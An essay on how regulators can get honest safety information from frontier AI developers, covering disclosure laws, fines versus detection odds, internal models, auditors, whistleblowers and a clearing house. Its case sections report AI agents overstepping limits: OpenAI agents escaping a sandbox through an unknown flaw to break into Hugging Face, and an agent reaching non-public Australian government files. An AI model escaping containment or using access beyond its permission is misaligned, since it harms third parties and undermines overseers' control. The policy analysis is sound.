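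The regulator can change the limit as evidence arrives, but only as its own beliefs change. If its tests raised its estimate of the probability that the technology is beneficial to 80%, and it expected to learn nothing more, the best limit in the example would rise to 60 units. If its estimate fell to 50%, it would stop development at once. It should not raise the limit in response to a developer's claim of good news, since a developer with weak evidence would make the same claim as one with strong evidence.

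The drawback of this caution is that even a developer with excellent private evidence has to stop. The regulator can reduce this drawback only by learning more itself, which is why Koh and Sanguanmoo stress the importance of expertise in regulation. Developers that stop before the limit have probably found bad news, so the regulator may also learn something from them. But a developer that reaches the limit may have found good news, weakly encouraging news or nothing at all.

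Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that development is irreversible, because nobody can unlearn how to build something. They also assume that the regulator can see how far development has gone. A developer that could train a model in secret could ignore the limit.

### Would more competitors help?

Competition helps a regulator that buys closures from plant owners, because each owner's rivals set the price, but it may not make AI developers' claims more reliable. Callander and Li (2024), in *Regulating an Innovative Industry*, find that competition makes it harder for a regulator to extract firms' information. In their model, the regulator decides whether to approve an innovation, and only the firms developing it know its effects. As the number of firms and the innovation's expected benefit grow, the firms become less likely to persuade the regulator to approve it.

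Callander and Li say that this reverses the economist Kenneth Arrow's "replacement effect". Arrow argued that a monopolist has less reason to innovate than a firm in a competitive market, because its new product would replace profits it already earns. That weaker incentive could also make a firm's claims more credible. Suppose a new system would earn $100 million. An established company that would lose $80 million of existing profits by selling it gains only $20 million, while a newcomer gains $100 million. If releasing a harmful system would cost either company $50 million in damages, only the newcomer would want approval for a system it knew to be harmful. The regulator could therefore trust the established company's request for approval, but not the newcomer's.

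## Do today's disclosure rules reward honest AI developers?

Legislators have so far ordered developers to publish or file certain documents, and set fines for missing or false ones, rather than adopting any of these auctions, licences or menus. Whether these rules reward honesty depends on how likely officials are to notice a lie and how much they can fine the developer for it.

### What developers must report

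California passed the first American law of this kind, SB 53, in September 2025. It covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and puts most duties on those with revenue above $500 million a year. According to AGORA's copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these large developers must publish a framework explaining how they judge whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what they will do about it. A catastrophe is a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, and in which a model helped someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaped control.

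When a large developer releases a new model, it must summarise its assessments of these risks, their results, and the role of outside evaluators. About every three months, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any such assessments of the models it uses internally.

The developer chooses its own danger thresholds, and the law then requires it to follow its framework. This gives it a reason to promise little, so that it has fewer commitments to break.

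SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. This exception protects a developer that honestly underestimates its system, which can easily happen when tests are uncertain. It also makes lies harder to punish, because showing that a statement was wrong does not prove that the developer lied. Developers may black out trade secrets and security details in what they publish, but they must generally explain why and keep the full version for five years.

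New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments to align it with California's law. The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Unlike California, New York also requires large developers to register with the state's financial regulator, which can add reporting requirements later.

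Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the act closely tracks the California and New York laws. Its main addition is an annual independent third-party audit, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says will start in 2028 and has no equivalent in either state. The auditor checks whether the developer is following its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could still pass.

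In the European Union, developers that have signed the AI Act's code of practice must give the regulator detailed reports on their most capable models when those models go on the market. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary and sets no legal penalty for a company that breaks it. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that six technology companies had agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

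| Rule | Outside check on what the developer reports | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | None required | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | None required | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Annual audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU AI Act | The regulator can request more documents | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
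| White House accord | External auditor | None |

### What a lie costs

In an earlier example, six months of extra safety work cost a developer $30 million. Suppose a developer's own tests show that its new model is dangerous, and it can avoid this delay by leaving the result out of its report. The fine deters this omission only if the fine multiplied by the chance of detection is more than $30 million.

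Under SB 53, even certain detection would not make hiding the result unprofitable. The developer would pay at most $1 million for the violation and come out $29 million ahead. The Attorney General might count one hidden result as several violations, such as a false public report and two false quarterly summaries. But even with certain detection, removing the gain would take more than 30 violations under SB 53, or 11 in New York.

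The European fine can be large enough to deter the lie. For a developer with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum is $600 million, so a detection chance of just over 5% would be enough. If the regulator usually charged a tenth of the maximum, the chance would have to be more than 50%. For a developer with a turnover of $1 billion, the maximum is $30 million, so even certain detection would only cancel the gain.

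The next table compares these fines with two that are not law. SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have set fines of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would set a maximum of $1 million per violation per day, according to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

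| Rule and assumption | Largest fine | Detection needed to deter a $30 million gain | Detection needed to deter a $300 million gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | Impossible | Impossible |
| RAISE Act, one repeat violation | $3 million | Impossible | Impossible |
| SB 1047, $500 million of computing | $50 million | 60% | Impossible |
| FRONTIER Act, 180 days | $180 million | 17% | Impossible |
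| EU AI Act, turnover of $20 billion | $600 million | 5% | 50% |

Both states lowered their fines while revising their bills. A California State Assembly analysis lists a cut in SB 53's maximum fine from $10 million among the changes that narrowed the bill. New York's bill originally allowed up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one, and the amendments cut both limits to a tenth, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Even before these cuts, a fine could have offset a gain of at most $30 million.

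A developer that lies risks more than the fine, because SB 53 leaves other legal remedies in place and customers, investors and employees may abandon a company that has lied about safety. If the chance of detection is 20%, the combined losses from being caught must exceed $150 million to deter the lie, and the state's fine accounts for at most $1 million of that. The law probably helps most by making developers put claims on record that others can later prove false.

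Smaller developers have even less to fear from these fines. The California and New York laws also forbid them to make false statements about catastrophic risk, but the clauses that set fines for such statements mention only large developers.

### Models that stay inside the company

The chance of detection is probably lowest for models that a developer uses but does not release. Customers, researchers and journalists can examine a released model whether or not its developer is honest. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares the rules in California, New York and the EU with a proposed federal law, and concludes that regulators cannot reliably find out for themselves which internal systems exist, what they can do or how companies use them.

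Internal models may also be the riskiest, because companies often run them with fewer safeguards and may let them read private code, start training runs or direct other AI systems.

California's and New York's laws cover internal use, but the regulator receives only summaries, and neither law sets up an independent way to verify them. A developer must review its risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines "extensively". The developer also decides which changes to a model are large enough to disclose. Kwon and Casper imagine a model that a developer assesses in January, then trains further and connects to new tools every day in February. By March the model may be much more capable, even though the developer could truthfully have called each change minor.

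New York's regulator will learn from the state's register which companies to watch, but not what models they have. California has no register. In the EU, developers must submit the detailed reports when a model goes on the market. For a model that stays inside the company, the regulator mainly receives a general description of the developer's safety procedures.

Regulators may have the power to demand more information but not know when to use it. The federal bill that Kwon and Casper studied would let officials request a developer's code, training data and model weights, but officials would first have to know that the developer had a system worth asking about.

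Kwon and Casper analyse legal texts, so they cannot show that any developer is hiding a dangerous model. Illinois passed its audit requirement after they wrote. Audits could reduce the problem in Illinois if the auditor sees how a company manages its internal models and the framework under audit covers those models in enough detail.

### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face breach?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It had switched off some safeguards and confined the models to a sandbox, a computing environment without internet access. AI agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its agents were responsible.

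Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, conclude that the state laws arguably would not have required OpenAI to report this. All three states define a "critical safety incident" using the same four categories. Three of the categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to a catastrophe, and nobody was hurt.

The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. The deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased.

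- **Deception.** The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions, but they may simply have used every available means to complete their task. The public did not know whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.
- **Outside a test designed to provoke it.** This is arguably true. OpenAI was testing the models' ability to attack, but as far as Arnold and Llerena knew, it had not planned for an attack on a real company.
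- **Increased risk of catastrophe.** This is the hardest to establish, because the breach did limited damage and was a long way from killing 50 people.

A developer in OpenAI's position could therefore keep quiet without breaking the law or lying. Arnold and Llerena object that these laws require a report only if a model was deceptive or dangerous, which officials often can't determine without a report. They would instead require reports of incidents that were unexpected, revealed an advanced ability in a field such as biology or hacking, or exposed a security failure.

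Even a compulsory report would have contained little, because California requires only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. Arnold and Llerena wanted to know how strong the sandbox was, how long OpenAI took to notice the escape, and whether it had seen similar incidents before.

The European code of practice may come closer to covering such a case. Kwon and Casper note that it requires developers to report serious cybersecurity breaches even if they never release the model involved.

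OpenAI published its account without a clear duty to do so, which gave critics far more to question than silence would have. Arnold and Llerena warn that while reporting remains almost entirely voluntary, companies that volunteer information will face more scrutiny than those that do not. Honest developers are worse off under this system if investors or politicians mistake other developers' silence for a better safety record.

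### What sellers tell public buyers

*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence of what companies disclose when nobody can punish them for leaving things out. The researchers studied a form with 23 open questions that American state and local governments ask AI vendors to complete. They scored 39 completed forms and interviewed 19 people who wrote or used them.

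Vendors were best at explaining what their product was for, and 16 of the 39 forms received the top score for this. Twenty-two forms received the lowest score on training data. One vendor wrote only that it had collected its data "with proprietary methods". More than half of the forms (21) gave no performance results, although 18 of these mentioned a way of measuring performance. No vendor reported a result on a publicly available dataset, so buyers could not easily compare products or repeat a test.

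In theory, unravelling would lead vendors with good results to publish them, but several things seem to prevent this. Some officials lacked the expertise to interpret technical answers, and one said they only wanted to know whether the product solved their problem. Many vendors had also built their products on another company's model and did not know what data that model was trained on, so a vendor might leave an answer blank without hiding anything.

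Vendors had reasons to be vague even if their products were good. The coalition of governments behind the form publishes many of the answers in a searchable register, which vendors treated as a place to advertise. Vendors also worried that competitors could use public-records laws to read whatever a vendor told a government.

California and New York have addressed this last problem by exempting incident reports and internal risk summaries from their public-records laws. Their fines, although small, also make silence riskier than it was for the vendors in the study, so the study is only a rough guide to how large developers will behave. It suggests that companies answering open questions will describe their strengths more readily than they report their test results. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend that governments combine such forms with independent audits or trials.

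### Two disclosures by OpenAI

Two of OpenAI's actions in the late summer of 2026 suggest different answers. On 1 September, it declared that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach "Critical", the highest level in its own safety framework, for cybersecurity. The declaration had drawbacks for OpenAI, which had already paused some internal work on the model in August, when it said it could not rule out this rating. It then gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full hacking abilities, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

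In the other case, an OpenAI agent gained access in June to non-public files on an Australian government portal. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 10 to 40 days later.

| | Astra's Critical rating | Access to the Australian files |
|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI disclosed | An ability of its model | Something its agent had done |
| Who else could have discovered it | Outside testers and, after release, users | Perhaps the portal's operators, from their own records |
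| Possible benefit to OpenAI | Evidence that the model is very capable | Little beyond credit for coming forward |
| Timing | Before public release | About three months after the event |

Reputation could explain both. After the Hugging Face breach, many people were watching for signs that OpenAI was understating its models' abilities, and a high rating also impresses customers who want a strong model to defend their networks. News of another intrusion would only embarrass the company, so it had a reason to delay telling anyone. But if it expected the Australians to find out eventually, it would also have a reason to tell them itself.

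Legal caution could explain them too. SB 53 required OpenAI to follow its own framework and summarise its risk assessments when it released Astra, so a false rating could have broken the law. The fine for that was trivial, but lawsuits after a serious attack might have been expensive. In the Australian case, lawyers might have wanted to establish what the agent had read before the company admitted to anything.

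The third possibility is that OpenAI was honest. It may have given Astra the rating its staff believed was right, and spent August and early September working out what had happened in Australia. A careful investigation can take several weeks, and a company determined to hide the intrusion could have said nothing.

The known facts do not settle which explanation is right, and more than one may be true. OpenAI's internal messages from August would be better evidence, particularly if they showed when the company understood what the agent had done and why it waited. The cases fit a pattern in which a company discloses sooner what others are likely to find, but two cases from one company cannot establish that pattern.

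The state laws would probably not have made OpenAI tell Australia any sooner. Reading the files would count as a critical safety incident only if the agent had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed an increased risk of catastrophe. Even then, under California's law, OpenAI would have reported the incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. That law does not require a developer to inform a foreign government whose files its agent has read.

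### Evaluators inside the company

One proposal would place outside evaluators inside AI companies, where they can see unreleased models. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to this in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same.

Kwon and Casper mention a stronger form of access at American nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site and see monitoring data in real time. The inspectors don't need an invitation from the operator, whereas an AI company that volunteers access could withdraw it after an unwelcome finding.

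An embedded evaluator must also be able to share what it learns, which METR could not fully do in its published assessment of Anthropic. A regulator could solve this by requiring confidential access to the full assessment.

Better detection would achieve little under SB 53 without larger fines. If an evaluator raised the chance of detecting a lie from 5% to 50%, the average fine would rise from at most $50,000 to at most $500,000, still far below the $30 million gain from lying. The same improvement could raise the average European fine for the developer with a turnover of $20 billion from $30 million to $300 million.

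### Licensed private regulators

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a market for regulation in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would decide what results it wanted, such as an acceptable level of risk, and license private regulators to achieve them. Each developer would have to hire one of these regulators, and the regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods. The government would need to supervise only the regulators, and could revoke the licence of any that failed.

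The FRONTIER Act includes a version of this idea. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it in the House, according to Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The bill would require the largest developers to retain a licensed verification organisation to assess continuously whether they were keeping catastrophic risk acceptably low. The commentary *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* estimates that the requirement would cover roughly five companies.

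Verifiers with so few clients could be eager to please them. If two verifiers shared five clients that paid equal fees, a verifier that lost one client would lose at least a third of its income. Licences did not keep Gujarat's pollution auditors honest. The experiment there suggests that the government should assign verifiers to developers, pay the verifiers from a common fund and have someone else repeat some of their tests. New York already plans to charge large developers for administering the RAISE Act, so collecting money for such a fund should not be difficult.

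The same concern applies to the audits in Illinois. According to *IL AI Safety Measures Act*, a summary of the law by the technology supplier Carahsoft, auditors cannot have a financial interest in the developer. This would presumably stop them from owning its shares, but an auditor that the developer chooses and pays would still want to be hired again.

### Employees who speak up

Employees can reveal information that no document shows, such as a test result that managers decided to leave out. Kwon and Casper argue that protecting employees is essential because they may be the only reliable source of information about violations inside a company.

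SB 53 bars developers from punishing employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents when those employees report certain dangers or violations. If such an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the employee who made the report, and share the reports with directors every quarter. The RAISE Act has no such protections, while Illinois has added duties on internal reporting.

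Secrecy becomes riskier as more employees know what is being hidden. If 30 employees know about a hidden test result and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does so is 45%. With ten employees it is 18%, so a developer with something to hide would want to tell fewer people. But the company's safety staff need to know about dangerous results to act on them.

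SB 53's whistleblower protection is narrow. The employee must reasonably believe that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger, or that the company has broken the law's disclosure rules. If OpenAI had no duty to report the Hugging Face breach, hiding it would not have broken those rules. The new protections cover reports to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people within the company, but would apparently not have covered an employee who contacted the Australian government directly. California's general whistleblower law still applies, and may protect some employees whom SB 53 does not. An employee who wins a case can recover legal fees, but SB 53 offers no reward to those who report.

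### A clearing house for dangerous capabilities

The other remedies mainly make dishonesty riskier, but a clearing house could also make honesty more useful to the developer. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, from the think tank IAPS, proposes that a US government office receive reports of abilities that could be used for harm or for protection, and pass the important ones to agencies and companies that can respond. For example, if a developer reported that its model could break into a common type of server, engineers could fix the flaw before criminals had a similar model. The developer would then be less likely to face lawsuits over attacks.

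This would fill a gap in the state laws, which require quick reports of certain incidents but not of newly discovered abilities. IAPS also recommends that developers and officials agree on common terms for describing abilities, and that developers set up a way for independent researchers to send them reports. Its plan covers only American companies and the American government, so it would not have ensured a warning to Australia.

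Arnold and Llerena add that reports are of little use if they stay in a state agency that lacks the authority or expertise to act, and that some state laws limit how agencies can share what they learn about internal models. They would also let companies submit some reports in anonymous, combined form, so that developers don't suffer for looking hard for problems and finding them. They would set minimum standards for risk assessments, because a company that must report only what its assessments find has a reason not to look hard.

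IAPS allows both voluntary and compulsory reports. Developers would report more willingly if the clearing house could not pass their names to the officials who decide whether to delay their models. But those officials would then lack the information they need most, so the government would probably have to make reporting compulsory for the most dangerous abilities and check for itself.
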